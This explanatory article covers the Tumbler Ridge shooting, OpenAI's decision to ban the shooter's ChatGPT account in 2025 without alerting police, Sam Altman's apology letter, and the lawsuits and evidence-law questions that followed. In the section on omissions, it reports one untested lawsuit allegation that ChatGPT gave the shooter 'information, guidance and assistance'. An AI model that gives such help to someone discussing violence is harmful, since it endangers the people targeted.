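# Sam Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's failure to report the shooter

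## The shooting and how OpenAI's role became known

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in northeastern British Columbia, Canada. She then killed herself. Ten days later the public learned that OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had banned her account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence and had not told the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in a letter dated April 23, 2026. Victims' families and the province of British Columbia have since sued OpenAI, which is contesting the suits.

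OpenAI had to decide when a user's messages to its chatbot justify calling the police, as any company running a popular chatbot may have to.

### The attack

Tumbler Ridge has about 2,400 residents and one secondary school, which had 191 students that year. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, polices the town. Van Rootselaar, a former student of the school, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. She then went to the school, where she killed five students and an education assistant. She shot herself as police closed in.

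Two days later, the police named the dead in B.C. RCMP's *RCMP publicly confirm victims of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The students were Abel Mwansa, Kylie Smith, Zoey Benoit and Ticaria Lampert, all 12, and Ezekiel Schofield, 13. The education assistant was Shannda Aviugana-Durand, 39. Jennifer Jacobs, 39, and Emmett Jacobs, 11, died at the home. The town's mayor, Darryl Krakowka, who had lived there for 19 years, said before the names came out that he would know every victim.

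Reports of the attack give different death tolls, mostly because they count different things. Van Rootselaar killed eight people, and nine died including her. Some later reports, such as KIRO 7's *Bellingham man charged with conspiring to commit murder* (2026), give six, which counts only the victims at the school. The figure of ten in the earliest coverage was a mistake. B.C. RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026), issued on the evening of the attack, listed six victims dead in the school, two in a residence and one who had died on the way to hospital, as well as the suspect. The victim reported to have died on the way to hospital had survived, and by the next day the total had been corrected to nine (Global News, 2026).

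Police first reported that two people had been airlifted to hospital and about 25 others had lesser injuries. The usual count of the wounded became 27, but only two of the survivors had gunshot wounds. One of them, 12-year-old Maya Gebala, suffered a severe brain injury and did not leave hospital until October.

Police said on February 11 that they believed Van Rootselaar had acted alone, but on October 6 American prosecutors charged James Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, with conspiracy. KIRO 7 reported the allegation that the two had been in frequent contact for six months before the shooting. The complaint accuses Bryant of advising the shooter, sending her money and helping to set up a livestream (Owen, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court*). Bryant has pleaded not guilty, no court has tested the accusations, and the trial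 is due to start on December 21.

### How OpenAI watches for misuse

OpenAI treats violent activities as a violation of its ChatGPT usage policy. Hundreds of millions of people use the company's products, far too many for staff to monitor by reading, so an automated system first scans for possible misuse and flags accounts whose conversations may break the policy. A flag alone reveals little about a user's intent, since a novelist and a person planning an attack can both write at length about a shooting.

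OpenAI staff then read the flagged account and decide whether the user has broken the policy and whether the case warrants telling the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described this human review in a letter to the Canadian government.

The first decision can lead to a ban, which closes the account. Banned users may still try to open another account, and OpenAI has a separate system meant to catch those who do.

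The second decision can lead to a referral, in which OpenAI passes information about a user to the police on its own initiative. In June 2025, the referral threshold was credible and imminent planning of serious violence. This was a much higher bar than a breach of the usage policy, so OpenAI could close a user's account without notifying the police. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it is cautious about referrals because it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause people and their families (*OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago*, 2026).

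A referral differs from a response to a legal order. Police who are already investigating someone can seek orders that require a technology company to preserve evidence or hand it over, but they first need to know there is something to ask for. The RCMP knew Van Rootselaar from earlier visits to her home, but OpenAI had told them nothing about what she typed into ChatGPT.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged her account, staff reviewed it, and the company banned it. Company leaders decided against a referral after an internal debate, which the Journal described from unnamed sources. Later coverage often conflates flagging with review. Fortune (2026) and Depner (2026) wrote that OpenAI's employees had flagged the account, whereas O'Leary reported that the software flagged it and employees reviewed it. The distinction matters because a flag means only that a program found something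 suspicious. It would be easy to excuse a company for missing one flag among many, but here people read the conversations and made a decision about them.

### How the ban came to light

OpenAI happened to have meetings with the British Columbia government in the week of the attack. Premier David Eby gave reporters the dates on February 23, the radio station CJME reported. In the first meeting, at around 1:30 p.m. on February 10, Rick Glumac, the provincial minister of state for artificial intelligence, discussed regulation with the company. The RCMP had received the first report of a shooter at about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time, but the news was not yet public.

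Police named Van Rootselaar on February 11. A couple of hours later, Eby's principal secretary, Meghan Sali, met OpenAI's representatives to discuss a possible office in the province, in a meeting scheduled weeks before. On February 12, OpenAI asked Sali how to reach the RCMP. The province forwarded the request to its director of policing and law enforcement services, who put the company in touch with the police, according to a provincial statement quoted by Global News.

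The province says OpenAI did not mention the shooter at either meeting, and did not tell any member of the government then, or when it asked for the contact, that it might have evidence. "The time frame is what makes me angry," Eby said.

How much OpenAI is to blame for that silence depends on the day. Nobody had publicly identified the shooter when Glumac held his meeting, so OpenAI had no name to look up. February 11 is harder to judge because the name had been public for perhaps two hours, long enough for someone at OpenAI to search its records. Neither Eby's remarks nor O'Leary's letter establishes when OpenAI matched the name to the banned account, or whether the people who met Sali knew about the match. The request on February 12 suggests that someone at OpenAI had made it by then. This account comes from a government that later sued OpenAI, though OpenAI's own statements are compatible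 with it.

The public still did not know about OpenAI's role. On February 13, police said in B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that a specialized team was going through the suspect's online activity, but they did not mention OpenAI.

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on Friday, February 20, reporting that OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's account but decided not to call the police. The paper relied on unnamed people for what happened inside the company, but an OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed on the record that the company had banned the account and had judged that the activity did not meet its criteria for a referral. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) followed the same evening. The RCMP also confirmed that day that OpenAI had contacted its investigators after the attack, infonews.ca reported.

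In a statement from the B.C. government (2026), Eby called the reports "profoundly disturbing" and said police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence held by digital services companies, including AI companies. In Ottawa, the federal minister of artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, contacted OpenAI over the weekend and summoned its senior safety staff to a meeting on Tuesday, February 24. The ministers of justice, public safety and culture also took part.

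O'Leary followed up on that meeting with a letter to Solomon, dated February 26, which disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had discovered the account only after the shooter's name became public, and had shared it with the police upon discovery. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported this that afternoon. The letter gives no date for the discovery, so OpenAI may have known of the second account on February 20, when its public statements concerned the first, or it may have found it later.

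The next day, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge* (2026), Eby said that OpenAI "did come forward" and had not tried to cover up the shooter's use of ChatGPT, though he still called the failure to alert police beforehand a "colossal, horrific mistake." OpenAI was looking for a way to reach the RCMP within two days of the attack, which supports his account as far as the police are concerned. But the people of Tumbler Ridge learned of OpenAI's role from a newspaper, eight days after the company had asked for an RCMP contact.

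### Timeline

- June 2025: OpenAI bans Van Rootselaar's first account and makes no referral.
- February 10, 2026: Van Rootselaar kills eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself.
- February 11: Police name her. OpenAI meets Eby's principal secretary.
- February 12: OpenAI asks the province for an RCMP contact.
- February 20: The Wall Street Journal reports the ban, and OpenAI confirms it.
- February 26: OpenAI discloses the second account.
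- Early March: Solomon and Eby hold talks with Altman. British Columbia's chief coroner announces that an inquest into the deaths will consider the role of AI, as CKOM reported.
- April 23: Altman dates his letter of apology. Eby shares it on social media the next day.
- April 29: Families of victims sue OpenAI in federal court in California.
- September 2: Lawyers announce 30 more lawsuits, on behalf of school staff and students among others. Seven earlier suits were already before the same court, according to Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*.
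- September 18: News emerges that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss, which ask the court to end a case because the complaint, even if its facts are true, states no valid claim. The report is by Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.
- September 21: British Columbia sues OpenAI in California. The province asserts that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, as reported by Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.
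- October 6: American authorities arrest Bryant, who pleads not guilty later that month.
- November 19: OpenAI's request that the judge throw out the lawsuits and keep the shooter's chat records sealed becomes news, through McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.
- December 5: The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) and Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* report that OpenAI has lost on the second point, and that a California judge has ordered the conversations made public.

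## Altman's letter of apology

Altman apologized after British Columbia Premier Eby asked him to. On March 5, 2026, thirteen days after the public learned of the banned account, Eby and Krakowka held a conference call with Altman and O'Leary. According to Q107's *B.C. premier says OpenAI CEO is prepared to apologize to Tumbler Ridge*, Eby went into the call wanting an apology to the community and the parents. He also wanted OpenAI to join him in calling on the federal government for a duty to report.

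Altman agreed to both. "Everybody on the call recognized that an apology is nowhere near sufficient," Eby said in CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community, says B.C. premier*, though he also called it "completely necessary." He gave Altman some credit for taking part when he didn't have to. OpenAI confirmed the commitments that evening and said Altman would work with the premier and the mayor to "find the best way to convey his apology."

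The letter came out seven weeks later. At a press conference with Eby that week, Krakowka said he did not know when OpenAI would apologize, according to *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) in Tumbler RidgeLines, the town's local news site. Altman dated the letter Thursday, April 23. OpenAI sent it to Tumbler RidgeLines, which published the full text on Friday. AP reported that it appeared on Eby's social media the same day. A company spokesperson confirmed that the letter was genuine and declined to add to it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026).

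### The text

The letter is 13 sentences and about 230 words long. Altman addresses it to the community of Tumbler Ridge, calls the town's pain "unimaginable" and writes that he has often thought of its people over the past few months.

He then explains why the letter came ten weeks after the attack. He writes that Krakowka and Eby had told him of the anger, sadness and concern in the town, and that the three agreed he should apologize publicly but that the town first needed time to grieve. He adds that everyone grieves in their own way and time.

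This is a reasonable explanation for some delay, but it fits the seven weeks after the call better than the three weeks before it. "We agreed" also leaves out that Eby had asked for the apology. Krakowka's remark at the press conference suggests that the three men may have agreed to wait without setting a date.

In the next four sentences, Altman offers condolences to the entire community, writes that he cannot imagine anything worse than losing a child, and extends his sympathy to the victims, their families and the province.

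Only one sentence in the letter describes anything OpenAI did or failed to do. Altman writes that he is "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account the company had banned in June. He thus admits the ban and the lack of a referral, both of which OpenAI had confirmed in February. He does not say that the decision was wrong, that OpenAI broke its own rules or that a call to the police would have saved anyone. CP24's *Tumbler Ridge families seek US$1 billion in OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) used the broadcaster's own word, not Altman's, when it called the failure to inform the police "a mistake Altman apologized for."

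Most readers would probably take the sentence to mean that OpenAI should have called the police, because Altman apologizes for a specific omission by his company as well as for the deaths. That reading is open to argument, since people sometimes regret how a decision turned out while still thinking it was reasonable given what they knew.

Altman's letter contains no concession as definite as one O'Leary had made two months earlier. In her February letter to Solomon, she wrote that under the company's revised rules "we would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement," as CJDC-TV quoted her. By those rules, the June decision not to refer the account was wrong.

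After the apology, Altman writes that words can never be enough but that an apology is necessary to recognize the town's "harm and irreversible loss." He closes by repeating his pledge to Krakowka and Eby to "find ways to prevent tragedies like this" and promising that OpenAI will keep working with all levels of government. He names no measure or deadline, and he does not mention the more specific commitments he had already made elsewhere. According to CP24's *OpenAI CEO deeply sorry for not warning police* (2026), Solomon said that Altman had agreed to set up a point of contact with the RCMP and to direct people in crisis to local support services. On the March call, Altman had also agreed to help with recommendations for mandatory reporting.

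### What Altman left out

Altman does not mention ChatGPT in the letter, name the shooter, or explain why OpenAI banned the account. A reader who had not followed the news would learn only that there was an account and that the company did not tell the police about it.

He also omits the debate among OpenAI's staff that The Wall Street Journal had described. Altman's "we" covers both the people who reportedly wanted to call the police and the leaders who decided against it, and he does not say whether he knew about the case in June 2025. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the lawsuits filed in September allege that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the allegation.

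The letter also omits the referral threshold. This may have been kind, because the threshold was OpenAI's defence, and repeating it to grieving families would have sounded like an excuse. But it also meant that the town received an apology for the decision without an explanation of how the company had reached it.

Altman mentions only the account banned in June. OpenAI had already disclosed a second account, which means that the ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. He also does not discuss ChatGPT's responses to her, and OpenAI had not released the conversations when the letter came out. By then Cia Edmonds, the mother of Maya Gebala, had already sued, alleging that the chatbot gave the shooter "information, guidance and assistance." No court had tested that claim. If it is true, the apology addresses only part of the harm, because Altman expresses regret only for what OpenAI failed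 to tell the police.

Finally, he offers no money or other practical help. *Apology Accepted*, Truesdale's article on British Columbia's apology law, cites four elements of an apology identified by the psychologists Steven Scher and John Darley: remorse, acceptance of responsibility, a promise that the wrong will not recur, and an offer of repair. Altman's letter lacks the last of these. It expresses remorse clearly, accepts responsibility for an omission without calling it a fault, and promises to look for ways to prevent another attack.

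The provincial government later made the same complaint. On September 2, Niki Sharma (2026), British Columbia's attorney general, said that OpenAI had made "no meaningful efforts to address the harm" and that the commitments of Altman and O'Leary had "yet to be matched by meaningful action for the people most affected." She also mentioned the province's efforts to secure support for rebuilding, including a new school. Sharma was not a neutral party, since she was exploring legal action against OpenAI at the time and the province sued later that month.

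### Reactions

Eby posted the letter and called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient for the devastation done to the families." He had used nearly the same words in March, before Altman wrote the letter. He seems to have objected more to the idea that any apology could be enough than to the wording of this one. Daily Hive's *B.C. premier calls OpenAI CEO's Tumbler Ridge apology 'grossly insufficient'* reports that many people replying to his post pointed out that OpenAI's conduct was only one of the factors behind the attack.

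Mayor Krakowka gave no opinion of the letter, although he had helped to arrange it. In a statement included in a longer version of Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge*, the District, the town's municipal government, acknowledged that the letter "may evoke a range of emotions" and declined to comment on its contents. Krakowka said the District wanted "care, respect, and accountability" to remain priorities. He had good reason to say little, since residents were likely to disagree about the letter and a coroner's inquest was still to come.

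Edmonds rejected the apology in a statement that her Canadian lawyers issued on April 29, the day they announced the families' lawsuits in California. "Tumbler Ridge sees your 'apology,' Sam," she said. "We do not accept it." She called the letter "empty, soulless" and asked Altman whether he had used ChatGPT to draft it. CP24 reported that she also accused OpenAI of playing "a game of chance with our community."

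Edmonds's question about ChatGPT was an insult, and no evidence has emerged that a chatbot wrote the letter. Her criticism is still partly fair, because the letter is so general that much of it could have been written after almost any disaster. Edmonds wrote in the name of the whole town, but she is one parent, and her statement came out alongside a lawsuit.

The families' lawyers focused on the company's record. CFJC Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quoted the lawsuits: "After every tragedy, OpenAI promises to do better." The plaintiffs argue that the company never promises the change they think would matter, which is to stop ChatGPT from engaging with users about violence and self-harm. Altman does not promise this in his closing lines. Solomon also spoke to reporters that day, but about the lawsuits, saying that all options were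 on the table and that Ottawa would seek improvements in AI to protect citizens.

In *Accept Sam Altman's apology*, an open letter in Tumbler RidgeLines, a father in Thornhill, Ontario, urged the families to accept the apology and wanted a law to follow that would have made it unnecessary. He had no connection to the attack and wrote from 3,000 kilometres away, so his letter is better evidence of how the case looked elsewhere in Canada than of opinion in the town.

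### What the letter can do in court

Lawyers often advise clients not to apologize, because the other side may present it as an admission of fault. British Columbia passed a law in 2006 to remove that risk. Its attorney general at the time, Wally Oppal, told the legislature that the bill was designed to reduce litigation and help people settle disputes early. His speech is reproduced in the archive of the ODG legal discussion list.

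British Columbia's *Apology Act* (2006) gives apologies broad protection. It defines an apology as an expression of sympathy or regret, or other words or actions showing contrition, even if they "admit or imply an admission of fault." An apology is not an admission of fault or liability, and courts must not consider it when deciding who was at fault. *Canada: Safe to Apologize* (Barrett and Leon, 2006) notes that the Act also makes apologies inadmissible as evidence of fault in the province's courts, arbitrations and tribunals, except in criminal matters. In a ruling excerpted by BC Injury Law, a judge cited the Act in holding that a woman injured in an accident had not admitted fault by apologizing to the other person involved.

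Altman's letter would almost certainly qualify as a protected apology under British Columbia law. If the families had sued there instead of in California, they could not have used "deeply sorry" to prove that OpenAI was at fault. Nor could they have used an open admission that the decision not to report the shooter was a mistake, if Altman had made one.

But the Act is provincial law and, as Truesdale notes, applies only in British Columbia. The families sued in federal court in California, partly because Canadian law limits what they could recover. Their lawyers did not give the Apology Act as a reason, but suing there probably means the Act does not protect the letter. OpenAI could still argue that the Act helps define liability itself, and should therefore apply if the judge decides the claims under British Columbia law. That argument would be hard to win, because federal courts generally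 follow their own rules of evidence even when another jurisdiction's law governs the claim.

The Federal Rules of Evidence have no special protection for apologies. They normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statements are not hearsay when an opponent offers them. Altman is a defendant, and he wrote as the head of the other defendant, so the hearsay rule should not stop the plaintiffs from using the letter against either. The judge could still exclude all or part of it for other reasons, such as a danger of unfairly prejudicing a jury that substantially outweighed the letter's value as evidence.

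California's state courts take a position between the two. *Evidence Code section 1160* excludes expressions of sympathy about a person's pain, suffering or death as evidence of liability, but not statements of fault, even in the same letter. Advocate magazine's *Defense apologies at trial* explains that the section lets people say "sorry" without a jury taking it to mean "sorry for making a mistake."

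A state judge applying section 1160 would have to separate the sympathy in Altman's letter from any statement of fault. The condolences are clearly sympathy. The sentence about not alerting the police is harder to classify. The plaintiffs would call it a statement of fault, and OpenAI would answer that regretting an omission is different from admitting a duty to act. The section also covers only statements to the injured person or the family, whereas Altman wrote to an entire town. And it applies only to an "accident," which it defines as an event "not the result of willful action by a party." Van Rootselaar acted willfully but is not a party to the families' lawsuits, and the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of aiding her, so the two sides could dispute whether the shooting meets that definition.

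All this may matter less than it seems, because the letter proves little that OpenAI disputes. The company already admits that it banned the account and did not call the police. Altman does not address the harder questions of whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the shooter, what its reviewers concluded, and whether a report would have stopped the attack. The letter would probably be most useful to the plaintiffs in front of a jury, as a sign that OpenAI's chief executive regretted the decision.

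Edelson PC (2026), the Chicago firm representing the plaintiff families, mentions Altman's apology twice in its public description of the cases, each time directly after OpenAI's acknowledgment that it did not alert the police. The firm treats the letter as confirmation of that fact and does not claim that Altman admitted liability.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars the plaintiffs from using the reporting rules OpenAI adopted after the attack to prove that its old ones were negligent. The rule covers any step that would have made an earlier harm less likely, and it also bars using that step to prove a defective product or a need for a warning. The reasoning is that companies would hesitate to fix dangerous practices if every fix became evidence against them. A judge may admit the change for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it,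 so OpenAI would take a risk if it argued at trial that reporting accounts like this one was impractical. Altman's promise to "find ways" of preventing tragedies is too vague to count as a step under the rule, but O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account describes one directly.

On this point the federal court may be worse for the families than a state court would have been. California also has a rule against using later safety measures as evidence, but the Supreme Court of California held in *Ault v. International Harvester* that it does not apply to strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. In that case, the court let a passenger in a vehicle that had crashed show that the manufacturer had since changed the metal in the gear box. The Tumbler Ridge complaints include product liability claims, but federal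 Rule 407 expressly covers product defects.

Altman offered no help with the victims' costs, and fear of creating evidence would not fully explain why. California's Evidence Code section 1152 bars plaintiffs from proving liability with money that someone gives or offers "from humanitarian motives." Federal Rule of Evidence 409 is narrower but covers offers to pay medical and similar expenses. OpenAI could have offered to pay for Maya Gebala's medical care without giving her lawyers an admission of fault.

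## June 2025: why OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police

OpenAI says Van Rootselaar's conversations broke its usage policy but did not meet its threshold for referral to the police. Altman later apologized for the decision not to report them. The plaintiffs allege that safety staff saw the danger and that executives overruled them. OpenAI has not published the conversations or its record of the decision, so outsiders have had to judge both versions from press reports and court filings.

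### From the flag to the ban

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal. The Journal did not report whether the scenarios were a story, a fantasy or preparation for a real attack. Van Rootselaar was 17 at the time, according to *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), Tech Newsday's report on the claim Cia Edmonds filed in British Columbia in March.

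OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities," according to the company's first public statement, which appeared in The Associated Press' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The families' lawyers use stronger words. One of the April complaints calls it "gun violence activity and planning," according to Bond, who covered the lawsuits for NPR. The September complaints add the word "attack" before "planning," according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication.

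If the software had detected an actual plan, the case would have been much closer to the referral threshold. But the phrase may only name a broad category that covers both talk about gun violence and preparation for it.

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team then read the flagged conversations. According to the Journal, about a dozen employees went on to debate what to do. Some of them saw the writings as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The Journal did not report how many held that view or what the others argued.

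The leaders decided against a referral. OpenAI told The Associated Press that it had considered referring the account to the RCMP, so it had worked out which country the user was in and which police to call. It may not have had a contact at the RCMP, since it was still asking the province for one in February 2026, but there is no sign that this affected the decision.

OpenAI banned the account the same month. The ban enforced the usage policy, but it also meant the company could no longer monitor the user, at least through that account. If the leaders thought the case fell just short of the threshold, the ban removed the most likely source of further evidence. A Canadian law enforcement source told the American magazine Mother Jones in April 2026 that the ban "looks to me like they were trying to limit their corporate risk." The source was guessing at the motive from outside the company,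 and OpenAI would have lost the same information whatever the motive was.

### The referral threshold

O'Leary said the reviewers had been looking for "credible and imminent planning." A few days earlier, an OpenAI spokeswoman had given the Journal a slightly different standard, saying the activity had to amount to a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others." OpenAI used a third wording in a policy summary it posted in August 2025, two months after the ban. In the passage quoted by Mother Jones, the company wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others."

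These tests differ slightly. A person can pose a risk without having made a plan, so O'Leary's version is the hardest to meet. The August version drops "credible" and lets OpenAI decline to make a referral even when its reviewers find an imminent threat. The company may have had one internal rule and paraphrased it loosely. But the choice between "risk" and "planning" could determine whether OpenAI refers a borderline account to the police.

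Reviewers had to apply the threshold to text alone. The most helpful details would have been a named target, which they could check; access to a weapon, which would suggest that the user could carry out an attack; and a date, which would show how soon one might come.

A hypothetical user might write about a school shooting every day for a week without naming a real school, mentioning having a gun or giving a date. A reviewer might find this deeply worrying but could still conclude that it did not show credible and imminent planning, because nothing in the conversations distinguishes a plan from a violent story.

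Something like this probably happened in June 2025. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria because a user may pose a risk without discussing "the target, means, and timing of planned violence." She probably mentioned this in a letter about Tumbler Ridge because the absence of such details had counted against a referral. But she did not say outright that Van Rootselaar's conversations lacked them, and the plaintiffs imply that the conversations included them. According to Edelson PC's summary of the April complaints, the safety team found a "credible and specific" threat. A threat would be hard to call specific if the user had mentioned no target, weapon or date.

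All three versions also required the danger to be imminent, and the attack came eight months later. If the leaders concluded in June that Van Rootselaar was not about to attack anyone, they may have been right. American prosecutors' conspiracy allegation against James Bryant also suggests later planning, because they date his frequent contact with her to the six months before the shooting, after the ban. No court has tested that allegation.

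An imminence requirement suits emergencies, where police have hours to act, but it works badly when a teenager becomes dangerous over many months, because the company may no longer be able to see the threat by the time it is imminent.

### Who overruled whom

The public accounts of the decision come from people with very different knowledge and interests. The last account in the table is from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who responded to the September lawsuits the day lawyers filed them.

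| Account | What happened | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, February | Employees debated, some urged a call to the police, and leaders declined. | Reporting from unnamed people. OpenAI confirms the ban and that it considered a referral. |
| O'Leary, February | Human review found a policy violation but no credible and imminent planning. | OpenAI's official account, not under oath |
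| Edmonds's claim, March, in Tech Newsday | Moderators saw an imminent risk of serious harm, and leadership declined to alert the police. | Allegation in a B.C. court |
| Families' complaints, April, in Bond | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. | Allegation in a U.S. federal court |
| Complaints by school staff and students, September, in Bond | Chris Lehane or someone under him made the decision, and Altman ratified it. | Allegation in the same court, made "on information and belief" |
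| Kwon, September, in Bond | Lehane was not involved, and public relations played no part. | OpenAI's denial, not under oath |

Some of these accounts could be true together. A threat can be credible without being imminent, and OpenAI's threshold required both. The investigators may have believed that Van Rootselaar was dangerous and recommended calling the police, while the leaders replied that nothing showed she would act soon. They would then have agreed about much of the evidence but disagreed about whether to follow the rule.

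Edmonds's March claim is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's version because it alleges that the moderators applied the company's own test and found that the user met it. The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) described the allegation as OpenAI knowing that the shooter was planning a mass attack. The Journal's sources support a weaker claim, that some employees suspected she might be violent. That suspicion would have been a good reason to consider calling the police, but it is not the same as knowing of a plan.

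McIntyre reported in November that, according to the plaintiffs, two employees who reviewed the account believed the threat was credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. If only those two had read the conversations closely, the reviewers were unanimous and the rest of the dozen were second-guessing them, but they were perhaps a small minority if the whole dozen had read the conversations. The plaintiffs favour the first interpretation, and they describe a team reaching a conclusion, which makes the recommendation sound more settled than the debate the Journal described.

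The Journal and the complaints are also not fully independent sources. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published the week the story broke, took its account of the internal debate from the Journal and said only that OpenAI "potentially knew" about the shooting beforehand. The later complaints contain details that the Journal did not report, such as the name of the team, so the lawyers have evidently learned more since, though how they learned it is not public.

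The September complaints name the executives allegedly responsible for the overruling. Bond reported that the plaintiffs allege that Altman and Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, approve decisions about referrals. Deidre Rushlow, who taught seventh grade at the school, alleges that Lehane or "someone in his chain of command" made the decision in this case and that Altman ratified it.

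Lawyers use the phrase "on information and belief" for something their client thinks is true but does not know first-hand. This is normal at the start of a lawsuit when the other side holds the records, but here the phrase covers the central accusation. The plaintiffs do not firmly claim that Lehane made the decision personally, and they have not sued him.

British Columbia has sued both OpenAI and Altman, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). A chief executive is not generally liable for the company's wrongs just because he runs it. To hold Altman personally liable, the province will probably have to show that he took part in or approved the decision not to report the account.

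OpenAI's descriptions of its process leave the chain of command unclear. The company told the Journal that human reviewers can refer users to the police when they find an imminent risk of serious physical harm. If the reviewers had that power in June 2025, either someone must have explained why they could not use it, or they must have passed the case up themselves. Passing a hard case to a manager is normal in most organizations. Requiring an executive to approve every referral would be more troubling, particularly if the executive's main job were to protect the company's reputation.

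### Kwon's denial

Kwon emailed his statement to reporters on September 2. He said it was frustrating to see a lawyer suing OpenAI make false claims about its teams and about "individuals who were not involved in the process." His most definite denial in Bond's report was about Lehane. He said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been "involved with our original referral decision" or that the company's investigators "report to him in any way."

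Kwon also rejected the alleged motive, calling it "completely untrue" that the people at the centre of these decisions did not put safety first, or that political or public relations considerations influenced their decisions. The Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department report to him. He said they work to set standards for reporting users to the police and apply them in difficult situations, looking for signs of violence while protecting users' privacy. They also consult experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement.

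In the rest of the statement, Kwon said his staff choose this work because they care about keeping people safe, and that any working day could bring a decision that stays with them forever. He said he thinks every day about Tumbler Ridge, the victims and their families. He called the shooting a "constant and sobering reminder" of how hard the work is, according to Claims Journal. He also said OpenAI had treated the lawsuits with respect for the families and the courts and would continue to take part in them in good faith.

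Kwon was defending the role of people in a process that begins with software. It makes sense for people to decide whether to refer a user to the police, because they have to judge what that particular person intends. But because people made the June decision, OpenAI cannot blame it on the software, which found the account.

Kwon's denial about Lehane deserves more weight than the plaintiffs' allegation. He made it flatly, when the company knew that the plaintiffs would ask for emails and calendars that could disprove it, while the plaintiffs hedged. But the denial is narrow. In the statement as Bond and Claims Journal quoted it, Kwon does not say who made the decision, whether anyone else from global affairs took part, or whether Altman approved it. He describes whom the investigators report to in the present tense, which does not quite establish whom they reported to in June 2025. He is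 also speaking for his own part of the company, so he is well placed to know what happened but has an interest in how it looks.

The public relations motive is plausible but not obvious. OpenAI could have feared headlines about a chatbot that reports its users to the police, but it could equally have feared the ones it later got for not reporting the shooter. The September plaintiffs allege that the company either never considered the risk of deaths or accepted that risk to protect its brand. Those are different accusations, and making both suggests that the lawyers do not yet know which is true.

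Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, made a more general criticism, telling Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it." He was on the team before the decision and did not witness it. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that, in his experience, the company's safety leaders take preventing harm very seriously. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright. Both remarks could be true, since conscientious people can work under rules that their employer wrote with other interests in mind.

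### What OpenAI could have known at the time

Much of what now makes Van Rootselaar look obviously dangerous came out after the attack. The Journal reported that she had made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting and had posted pictures of herself at a gun range. Police had been to her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. OpenAI's reviewers had no access to police files. They might have found some of the public posts by searching for her by name elsewhere online, but OpenAI has not said whether they knew her name or searched for her.

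The reviewers had several days of conversations, which is much better evidence than a single remark. They may also have known that the shooter was young and unwell. The News International reported that a central issue in the judge's December ruling on the chat records was ChatGPT's exchanges with someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health difficulties and had allegedly asked for violent content. It is unclear from the report which of the two accounts those exchanges came from, but if it was the first, the reviewers could have read them in June.

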